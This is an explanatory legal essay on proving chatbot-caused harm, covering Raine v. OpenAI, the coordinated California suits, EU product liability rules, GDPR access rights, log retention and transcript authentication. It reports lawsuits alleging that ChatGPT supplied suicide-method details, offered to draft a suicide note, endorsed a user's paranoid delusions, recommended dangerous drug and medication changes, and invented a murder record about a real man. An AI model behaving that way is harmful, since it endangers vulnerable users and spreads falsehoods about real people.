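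In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, experts often rely on studies that compare exposed people with similar people who were not exposed. If the exposed group's risk is RR times as high (RR stands for relative risk), the exposure accounts for (RR − 1)/RR of the cases in that group. If three in 10,000 heavy chatbot users developed delusions in a year, compared with one in 10,000 similar people who don't use chatbots, RR would be 3 and chatbot use would account for two-thirds of the users' cases. A jury that knew nothing else about a particular user could find that the chatbot probably caused his delusions. If RR were 1.5, the share would be only one-third, and he would need other evidence. The share exceeds one-half only when RR is above 2, which some US courts have used as a rough threshold.

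Morrin and colleagues found no surveillance data on such harms, so people suing over chatbots have little evidence of this kind. But they may have the chat log, which records the exposure in more detail than is usual in a drug case.

Without the content of the conversations, somebody's use of a chatbot before being harmed is almost no evidence that the chatbot caused the harm. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

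The same conversations can also raise more than one question of specific causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case brought by his estate concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because he doubted the state case would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A jury could find that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other.

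### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August (Edelson PC, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late fall he was telling it about his anxiety and his feeling that life was meaningless. His parents allege that ChatGPT later gave him detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it presented itself as the only one who really knew him.

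The parents make seven claims. Four allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the family's loss, and a survival claim for what Adam could have sought himself. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

The plaintiffs argue that Adam's death resulted from deliberate design choices, not from a glitch. They blame features including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and a tendency to affirm whatever Adam felt. OpenAI would therefore support part of their case if it proved that ChatGPT had worked exactly as designed.

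In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of the platform caused his actions.

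| Claim | What is in dispute | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior occurred | Mostly context, since OpenAI relies on the chat history too | The complete log, with uploaded images and safety flags |
| It can recur | Relevant mainly to the order on safeguards | Reruns on current models, reports from other users |
| It is a defect | Whether the design was unreasonably dangerous or Adam misused it | OpenAI's rules for the model, its tests before release, the effects of safer designs |
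| It caused harm | Whether ChatGPT contributed to the death | Medical records, messages to friends and family, the timing of the chats, expert testimony |

Adam's earlier risk factors are serious evidence for OpenAI because they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But California law doesn't require ChatGPT to be the only cause. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the test is whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A person already at risk may also be especially vulnerable to harm from a chatbot. Records from before September 2024 could show whether Adam's condition had been stable for years or changed after he began to confide in ChatGPT.

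The figure of 100 is partly consistent with his parents' allegation that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources perfunctorily and then went on answering his questions. Suppose it wrote 500 messages about self-harm and 100 of them urged him to get help. If the other 400 were careful and supportive, the record would favor OpenAI. If 20 of those 400 gave him information that he used, the 100 would be a much weaker defense. It would also matter if directions to seek help became rarer as the conversations went on. A court could judge this better from the full log than from either side's selection.

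Plaintiffs also rely on such counts. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). Both terms are common in discussions of Greek philosophy, so the count doesn't show whether the chatbot used them to make suffering or death seem noble, as the family believes. A jury would need to read the passages to decide that.

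OpenAI's misuse defense depends partly on whether it could foresee such use, as GM's did with overloaded trucks. The log may show whether Adam tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards and how difficult it was. His parents also face a legal obstacle because US courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the chain of causation, though the exceptions vary by state.

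### The coordinated cases in California

Raine is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which puts similar lawsuits from different California counties before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) created the proceeding and covered 12 cases, including Raine and Allan Brooks's suit. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over, which the Raines probably liked least because their case was the oldest.

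Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that lawyers at a July 2026 hearing said the proceeding could soon grow from about two dozen lawsuits to 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 lawsuits by December 1. The court had not yet settled whether ChatGPT is a product, and no jury had decided whether it caused Adam's death.

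One judge can handle questions all the families share, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o and whether experts may testify that a chatbot can cause this kind of harm. Proving specific causation will still require separate evidence for each person.

State governments have sued on different grounds. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. Under consumer-protection law, a state can usually win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product injured a particular person. Courts may therefore rule on OpenAI's conduct in these cases without deciding the causal questions that the families face.

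### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims but can still sue for negligence. They would then need to show that OpenAI acted carelessly, and proving that depends more on internal records.

Earlier cases give limited guidance. Ayanian notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the 1984 California decision he cites was about taxing programs delivered on punch cards. He also cites a 2020 decision that held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery. That case concerned a physical object, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat software either.

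The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after heavy use of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

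In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Harrison Dupré in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, though she left room for them to argue the point again. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

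This ruling gives the California families only limited support. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove them. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Conway's distinction is also hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. An answer that tells a patient to stop her tablets is an expression, but the training that made the model likely to agree with her is part of the design. The lawyers who asked for coordination in California described the alleged defects as features, including persistent memory, sycophancy and constant availability. The woman in the medicine case would probably do better to argue similarly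 that the model tends to endorse patients' doubts about their medicines. Reruns with matched controls could help prove this tendency.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has largely settled whether software counts as a product. Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, and its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, include AI systems and software used over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially, for example through a major update.

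Liability is strict, and it covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

A developer might still argue that bad advice is not a defective product, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. However, a chatbot generates its own advice, while a newspaper only carries a columnist's, so a court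 could treat the chatbot's advice as part of how the software works.

Article 10 begins with the traditional rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The company can likewise ask for evidence she holds that it needs for its defense.

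Article 10 then lists conditions under which a court must presume part of her case.

| What the court presumes | Condition | How it might apply to the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The developer has the log but withholds it |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The chatbot broke a binding rule on medical software, if one covers it |
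| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The advice was plainly absurd, such as naming the wrong disease |
| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Her illness is one that commonly follows from stopping this medicine |
| Defect, causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that the point in question is likely | Nobody can explain why the model gave the advice, but it often repeats it in reruns |

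The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most important for AI, because the recitals list machine learning as an example of complex technology, and under them a claimant isn't expected to explain how an AI system works. But the directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more than 50%, the presumption would add little in a country whose courts already use that standard. It would help claimants more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a claim is true.

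EU directives take effect through national laws, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. The national laws can differ on some points, including whether a company can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A patient who sues a clinic for carelessly relying on a chatbot therefore still depends on national negligence law. So do people whose losses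 fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as job applicants whom an AI system unfairly rejects.

### The medicine case under both rules

Suppose the woman sues in California, and the log confirms that the chatbot told her to stop taking her tablets. She can argue that the chatbot was defective because an ordinary patient would expect it to send her to her doctor first. To establish causation, she has to prove that she stopped because of the answer and that stopping made her ill. A message she sent her daughter that evening could help show why she stopped, and her doctor's testimony could help show that stopping caused the illness.

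If jurors are 75% sure that a plaintiff stopped because of a model's answer and 65% sure that stopping made her ill, the chance that both are true is about 49%, assuming the two are independent. But courts usually ask jurors to decide each element separately, so she might still win. She loses if the evidence on either element is evenly balanced.

In October 2026, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know that reducing such medicines can bring on seizures, so general causation may be fairly easy to prove. The parents would still need evidence that she followed the schedule and that this led to her death.

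A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. His suit, covered in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, may depend on whether earlier treatment would have prevented or reduced the harm. In another case, parents allege that their 19-year-old son died from a drug combination that ChatGPT had recommended without warning him of the danger, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. Toxicology tests could show what he took, and the chat log could show what ChatGPT told him, but neither would prove that he took the drugs because of its advice.

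Suppose the woman sues in an EU country over a chatbot that the new directive covers. Her screenshot and medical records would probably make the claim plausible enough for the court to order the developer to disclose the log, the system prompt and any relevant test results. If the developer withholds the log, the court presumes a defect. Such disclosure orders are a bigger change in Europe than they would be in the United States, where parties can already demand extensive evidence from each other before trial.

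If she establishes a defect, and her illness is a typical result of stopping the medicine, the court also presumes the causal link. The developer then has to prove that the advice did not cause the illness, perhaps by showing that she had stopped taking the medicine before the chat. If the evidence on causation is evenly balanced, she wins under the directive but would lose in California.

The directive offers less help if the log no longer exists. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that deleted the log on a normal schedule may not have failed to disclose it. Neither system would help the daughter who can name only "some chatbot", because she doesn't know whom to sue.

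### Whether to ease the claimant's burden

The cost of proof is a strong reason to ease the burden. Suppose the woman could recover $60,000 for her illness but would need $100,000 of expert work to show why the model gave its advice. She won't sue even if she is certain to win, and the developer will pay nothing for harm it caused. A presumption of defect could remove most of that expense. It could also give developers a reason to investigate problems early, since they would need the results to defend themselves.

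But the same presumption makes weak claims more valuable. If a $1 million claim has a 5% chance of success, the company's expected loss is $50,000, so it may settle for about that much plus some of the legal costs it saves. If a presumption raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to $200,000, even if the chatbot did nothing wrong. Lawyers would then have reason to bring more such claims. Many European countries limit this effect by making the loser pay much of the winner's legal costs. US courts generally don't, so copying the directive's presumptions there could attract more weak claims than in Europe.

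Developers also warn that greater liability would slow innovation, and the history of vaccines gives this concern some support. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough drove some US manufacturers out of the market and raised prices. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for listed injuries without proof of fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. So making causation easier to prove need not drive producers away, provided the cost is predictable and widely shared.

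The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because the vaccine list depends on medical research that has no equivalent yet for chatbots. The largest developers could probably absorb many lawsuits, but a small company might abandon a health product after one. Developers could also respond by making chatbots refuse medical questions, which would protect some patients from bad advice and deprive others of good advice, especially people who can't easily see a doctor.

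The presumption against a company that withholds evidence is the easiest to defend, because the company can avoid it by complying with the court's order. Presuming causation from a typical injury is also reasonable when medicine has established the link, as with some untreated diseases. The same presumption is much riskier for suicide and delusions, which have many causes and often occur without a chatbot. A court that presumed causation too readily could hold a developer liable for a suicide that its chatbot had discouraged.

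## Who can see the conversation logs

Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI relied on a "full reading" of Adam's chat history in the Raine case, which it could do because it held the full history. Many people who report harm have only part of the relevant chat history, and their chance of getting the rest depends on who they are and how soon they ask.

### What a log adds to a transcript

A transcript is the text of a conversation that a user can copy or export. Ezell and colleagues want developers to also keep the inputs and outputs of every component of an AI system, including the filters that check an answer and the code that passes requests to tools. In the medicine case, these records could resolve questions that the woman's copy of the chat leaves open.

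| Question | Transcript | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot know about her doctor's instructions? | Only if she typed them in this chat | The memories and files supplied to the model |
| Did it rely on a web page? | A link, at most | The text the model received from the page |
| Did a safety filter react? | No | The filter's output |
| Did she request ten answers and screenshot the worst? | Usually only the answer on screen | Every answer, with times |
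| How did the model reason before it answered? | A summary, at most | The full written reasoning |

A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, so it can suggest what to test but cannot prove why the model answered as it did.

Logs also have gaps. If an agent uses a web browser, its log may consist of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. Some of this information is on the user's computer, so they suggest asking users to share it voluntarily, as many software companies do after a crash.

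They would put only redacted logs in incident reports and keep the complete versions for investigators who ask. For the woman's complaint, a redacted log might contain the advice, the model version and the filter's output, but not her diagnosis. That would show that the behavior occurred, but it might not be enough to judge whether the advice was a defect, because that depends on the details a redactor would remove first.

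### How long the evidence lasts

Developers set their own retention periods within the limits of privacy law, and they revise them often. These were the main rules for consumer accounts in late 2025:

| Product | If the user deletes a chat | What the company may keep longer | Export |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI removes it within 30 days | Data it needs for legal or security reasons | A file requested in settings |
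| Claude | Anthropic removes it within 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking its rules, for up to two years; chats that users allow for training, for up to five | A file requested in settings |
| Gemini | Google removes it from the account | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years, detached from the account | Google Takeout |

By default, Google also deleted Gemini activity after 18 months, while ChatGPT and Claude generally kept a chat in the user's history until the user deleted it. The user's own deletion is therefore often the greatest risk to the evidence. If the woman deletes the chat in anger on the day she falls ill and complains after five weeks of recovery, her screenshot may be the only record left.

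Sometimes no log exists. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers "zero data retention", under which they don't store conversations by default. A health app built under such an agreement may or may not keep its own records. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention can make a full investigation impossible and suggest restricting who qualifies for it.

For other users, they recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it if an investigation begins. They would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, giving financial decisions as an example. Health conversations would surely qualify too, but these are among the chats people most want companies to delete.

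### What users can demand

An export is the quickest way for a user to get a copy of her own messages, but the company decides what goes into it. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a legal right to more than the company chooses to export. She can ask whether the company is processing her personal data and obtain a copy of it, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients and, where possible, the retention period. The company normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

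Two 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make this right useful to someone gathering evidence. In one, the court held that a "copy" must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, which can mean whole documents if the person needs them to understand the data. In the other, a patient wanted his dental records because he suspected a mistake in his treatment. The court held that he could have a first copy free without giving a reason, even if he meant to use it against the dentist.

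The woman could therefore ask for her chats, her stored memories and probably any safety flags attached to her account. Her request wouldn't normally cover the system prompt, which usually contains nothing about her. A company can also withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, and in some cases it can withhold its own trade secrets. Article 15 doesn't require a company to keep data in case someone asks for it later.

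The right is harder to use when the person harmed is the subject of an answer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The account also contained real facts, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

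By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer told the story when someone asked about Holmen. A rerun would not have reproduced it, so the main evidence was the saved conversation. OpenAI said the complaint concerned an earlier version and that web search had improved accuracy. Noyb replied that the false information might remain inside the model, where neither Holmen nor a regulator could easily look for it. It added that OpenAI did not properly comply with Article 15, so Holmen couldn't find out what the company held about him.

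The change is good evidence that new users are less likely to see the accusation, but it isn't evidence of whether ChatGPT made the accusation in the first place, or whether it made it to Holmen's neighbors. Finding that out would require software to search other people's chats for his name.

The GDPR also helps Holmen by putting the burden of proof on the company, which must demonstrate that it complies with the accuracy rule. If his record shows that the answer appeared, OpenAI has to explain what it did to keep such data accurate, without Holmen having to explain how a language model produced a false account of a murder.

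### The dead and people who never had an account

Relatives can lose access to the evidence when the user dies. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the full history of her son's chats (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025). In its complaint, the estate says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as the reason (Dataconomy, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI publicly called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits.

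The estate did have some of the chats, because Stein-Erik Soelberg had posted several hours of videos of himself scrolling through them. In the posted chats, ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device. The complaint relies heavily on these chats, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*.

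The videos are strong evidence that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's delusions. They are weaker evidence about the killing, since none of the public chats discusses killing his mother or himself. Soelberg also chose what to film. Only OpenAI could tell whether the missing conversations show ChatGPT encouraging violence in his last days or urging him to see a doctor, which the complaint says it never did.

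OpenAI had some reason for caution. Adams never used ChatGPT, and the account belonged to the man who killed her. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that his estate has a different administrator, Emily Lyons, who is bringing the federal case. She would be the more natural person to consent to disclosure. But a rule that always required the user's estate to agree would let a violent man's family keep the evidence from his victims' relatives.

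US law gives families limited help in getting a dead relative's messages. In Ajemian v. Yahoo, the highest court in Massachusetts held in 2017 that federal privacy law allowed Yahoo to release a dead man's emails to his representatives if they consented on his behalf. The ruling did not require Yahoo to release them, as the personal website veda.ng points out. In Europe, the GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data and leaves member states to make their own rules. If the woman in the medicine case died, her daughter might have no right under Article 15 to see the chat she blames for the death.

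A plaintiff can eventually obtain the log through a lawsuit. Jane Doe sought another person's chats this way in her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). But a family may have to sue to learn whether it has a case. This is expensive for the family, and also for the developer if the log would have cleared it.

### Twenty million other people's chats

Litigants can also obtain the chats of people outside the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million chats to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

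OpenAI later objected to handing over even the sampled conversations in full. It proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, since nearly all of them had nothing to do with the publishers. Its security chief argued publicly that the demand would expose highly personal conversations of uninvolved people. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample anyway and then refused to reconsider (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*).

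Stein found that Wang had weighed users' privacy properly. She had limited the number of chats, OpenAI would strip out identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the evidence. According to the National Law Review, Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison of its users to people wiretapped by the authorities, because users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully. He also agreed with Wang that chats containing no copied articles were relevant, since they might support OpenAI's fair use defense.

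Voluntariness is the weakest of these reasons. A person who chooses to tell OpenAI's chatbot about her illness hasn't chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers. Removing names doesn't always hide her identity, because a rare disease, a small town and a daughter's school may be enough to identify a family. If everyone obeys the protective order, it protects her privacy more than de-identification does.

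A sample like this could provide good evidence that a behavior recurs, but it would do little to confirm one user's report. Suppose one conversation in a million contained advice to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. A random sample of 20 million would include about 20 such conversations. But Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* notes that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs. If there were 20 billion, the sample would have a one in 1,000 chance of including the woman's own chat, and nobody could tell that it was hers.

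In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An injured user who wanted to compare a model's behavior before and after a safety update could ask for the same kind of evidence, but she would have more trouble than the publishers paying someone to analyze millions of conversations.

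### The Tumbler Ridge chats

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims, their families and the province are suing OpenAI in California. OpenAI says that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but that she opened another. Sam Altman later apologized to the town because the company had not told the police about the banned account.

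Her chats became part of the court record, and OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered most of them released on December 8. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found the defendants had not met their burden of giving specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in court records. She also found a blanket seal especially inappropriate because much of the material had already appeared in the press.

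OpenAI's most consequential argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when companies may disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. In a dispute over sealing, Corley held only that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, so another developer could still make a fuller argument. An email company carries a message from one person to another, whereas a chatbot's developer receives the message and generates the reply, so the Act may not cover both. If it does cover chatbots, a person in Doe's position might be unable to get a harasser's chats from the developer in a civil case without the harasser's consent.

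OpenAI's other privacy arguments, based on British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation, failed partly because nobody else made them. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no one from British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

Corley allowed narrow redactions. Conversations with tactical advice on making explosives or other weapons will stay out of the December 8 release while the parties work out how to file them under seal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, which the plaintiffs had wanted removed. She wrote that how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems was a central issue in the cases.

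That reasoning could worry a living user who is thinking of suing, because the most private part of her conversation is often the best evidence of what the chatbot did wrong. Courts can protect an injured patient's medical details more readily than a dead killer's chats, but she can't be sure in advance that they will protect hers.

Regulators can also have difficulty getting documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company went to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company is entitled to test whether an order exceeds a regulator's powers, but in the meantime the commissioner has to investigate without those documents.

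### Whether a transcript is genuine

A user can fake a chatbot's answer in less than a minute. Every major browser has tools for editing the text of an open page, so she can change a reply on her own screen and take an ordinary screenshot of it. Cropping a screenshot is even easier and leaves every visible word genuine. She could also use an earlier message or her saved instructions to tell the chatbot to give a shocking answer to her next question.

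A share link is harder to fake. It opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's own website, so a visitor can be fairly confident that the words came from the developer's servers. The user could still have staged the conversation, because the page may not show their saved instructions or memories. Either the user or the developer can also remove the link later. Share links carry a privacy risk too. In the summer of 2025, some shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results after their owners ticked a box that made them discoverable, an option OpenAI later withdrew.

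A digital signature would be stronger. The developer's server would reduce the conversation to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone could then check the signature with the matching public key. If the woman changed "ask your doctor about stopping" to "stop", the check would fail. If the developer issued the signature on the evening of the chat, it also couldn't rewrite its own log later without detection, because the new version wouldn't match hers.

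The technology for signing conversation logs is old, and most email systems already sign outgoing messages in a similar way. OpenAI attaches signed data to the images its models generate to show where they came from. But in late 2025, exports from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not signed, so a user could edit them as easily as any other document. One objection to signing is that if someone stole a signed conversation about an affair or an illness, its owner could no longer pretend it was a forgery. Developers could reduce this risk by signing only when a user asks.

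A signature also verifies only the text it covers, so if the developer signed each answer separately, the woman could show the advice and leave out her earlier message about the rash. The signature would need to cover the whole conversation, and ideally a hash of the memories and the system prompt, so that an investigator could later check those too.

At present, the most practical test is for the developer to compare the screenshot with its log and tell the user whether they match. This needs no new technology, but the user has to take the developer's word for it. In US federal courts, whoever offers a document initially needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine, and their own testimony may be sufficient. The developer can then produce the log if it believes the screenshot is false. This seems a sensible model for complaints as well, since it requires almost no effort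 from an honest user and a forger is unlikely to succeed.

### Ways to open the log

The simplest design is to ask the user for consent when she makes her report, which costs almost nothing. She could tick a box on the form to let the developer read the reported conversation, with separate boxes for her memories and her earlier chats. Anthropic's privacy controls already give engineers more access to conversations that users submit as feedback.

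A user's chats may contain other people's secrets, such as her husband's diagnosis, and she can't really waive his privacy for him. A person in the middle of a delusion may also agree to anything. Both are reasons to keep the default narrow and let users withdraw consent. The more serious limitation is that consent can't help Doe or the Adams estate, because the account holder in each case was the person they feared or blamed.

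A developer can start preserving a log without anyone's consent, because keeping a log is much less intrusive than reading it. The developer could automatically save the conversation, its hidden context and the model version as soon as a report arrives, and keep them for six months. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so European law allows this in some cases.

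Storage would be cheap. Allan Brooks's chats ran to more than a million words, or roughly six megabytes of text. If a developer received 5,600 serious reports a week, as assumed earlier, each with a log that long, a year's worth would take up about 1.75 terabytes. Storing that much at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $35 a month. Even if images and tool records made the files a thousand times larger, storage would cost $35,000 a month, less than the $40,000 it would cost to read 200 logs at $200 each.

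The privacy risk is larger. Saved logs can leak, and an angry former partner could file a report just to stop someone's chats from being deleted. The copyright case shows how widely preservation can reach when no report is needed to trigger it. *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records that in May 2025, after the publishers alleged that OpenAI was deleting relevant logs, Wang ordered it to keep output data that was due for deletion. According to an OpenAI notice that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the order affected users of ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and many business customers, but not those on Enterprise or Edu plans.

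Within days, Wang refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs did not end until that September. For months, people who deleted their chats could not be sure the chats would be erased. A rule that saved only reported conversations would affect far fewer people, and a developer that followed one might find it easier to resist a broader order.

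A neutral examiner could read the log when the user and the developer disagree about it. The examiner would see the whole record, including the system prompt, but report only the answers to questions both sides had agreed on, such as whether the advice appeared and whether the user had mentioned her doctor's instructions. This would protect the developer's trade secrets without making the user rely on the developer's reading of the log.

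Having an examiner read the log for every complaint would cost too much. At an assumed $1,000 a case, examining all 5,600 weekly reports would cost about $290 million a year. If only 2% of reports led to a dispute over the log, examining just those would cost less than $6 million. Users may also object on privacy grounds to another person reading their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. An examiner should therefore need the account holder's permission or a court order. Even then, the examiner can only read what the developer supplies, so the design depends on the developer preserving the logs honestly.

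Under an adverse inference, if a developer loses or withholds a log it should have kept, the decision-maker assumes that the log would have supported the user. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a rule of this kind for companies that disobey disclosure orders. US federal courts have a stricter rule for lost data. They can tell a jury to assume the data was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Careless deletion can lead only to milder remedies.

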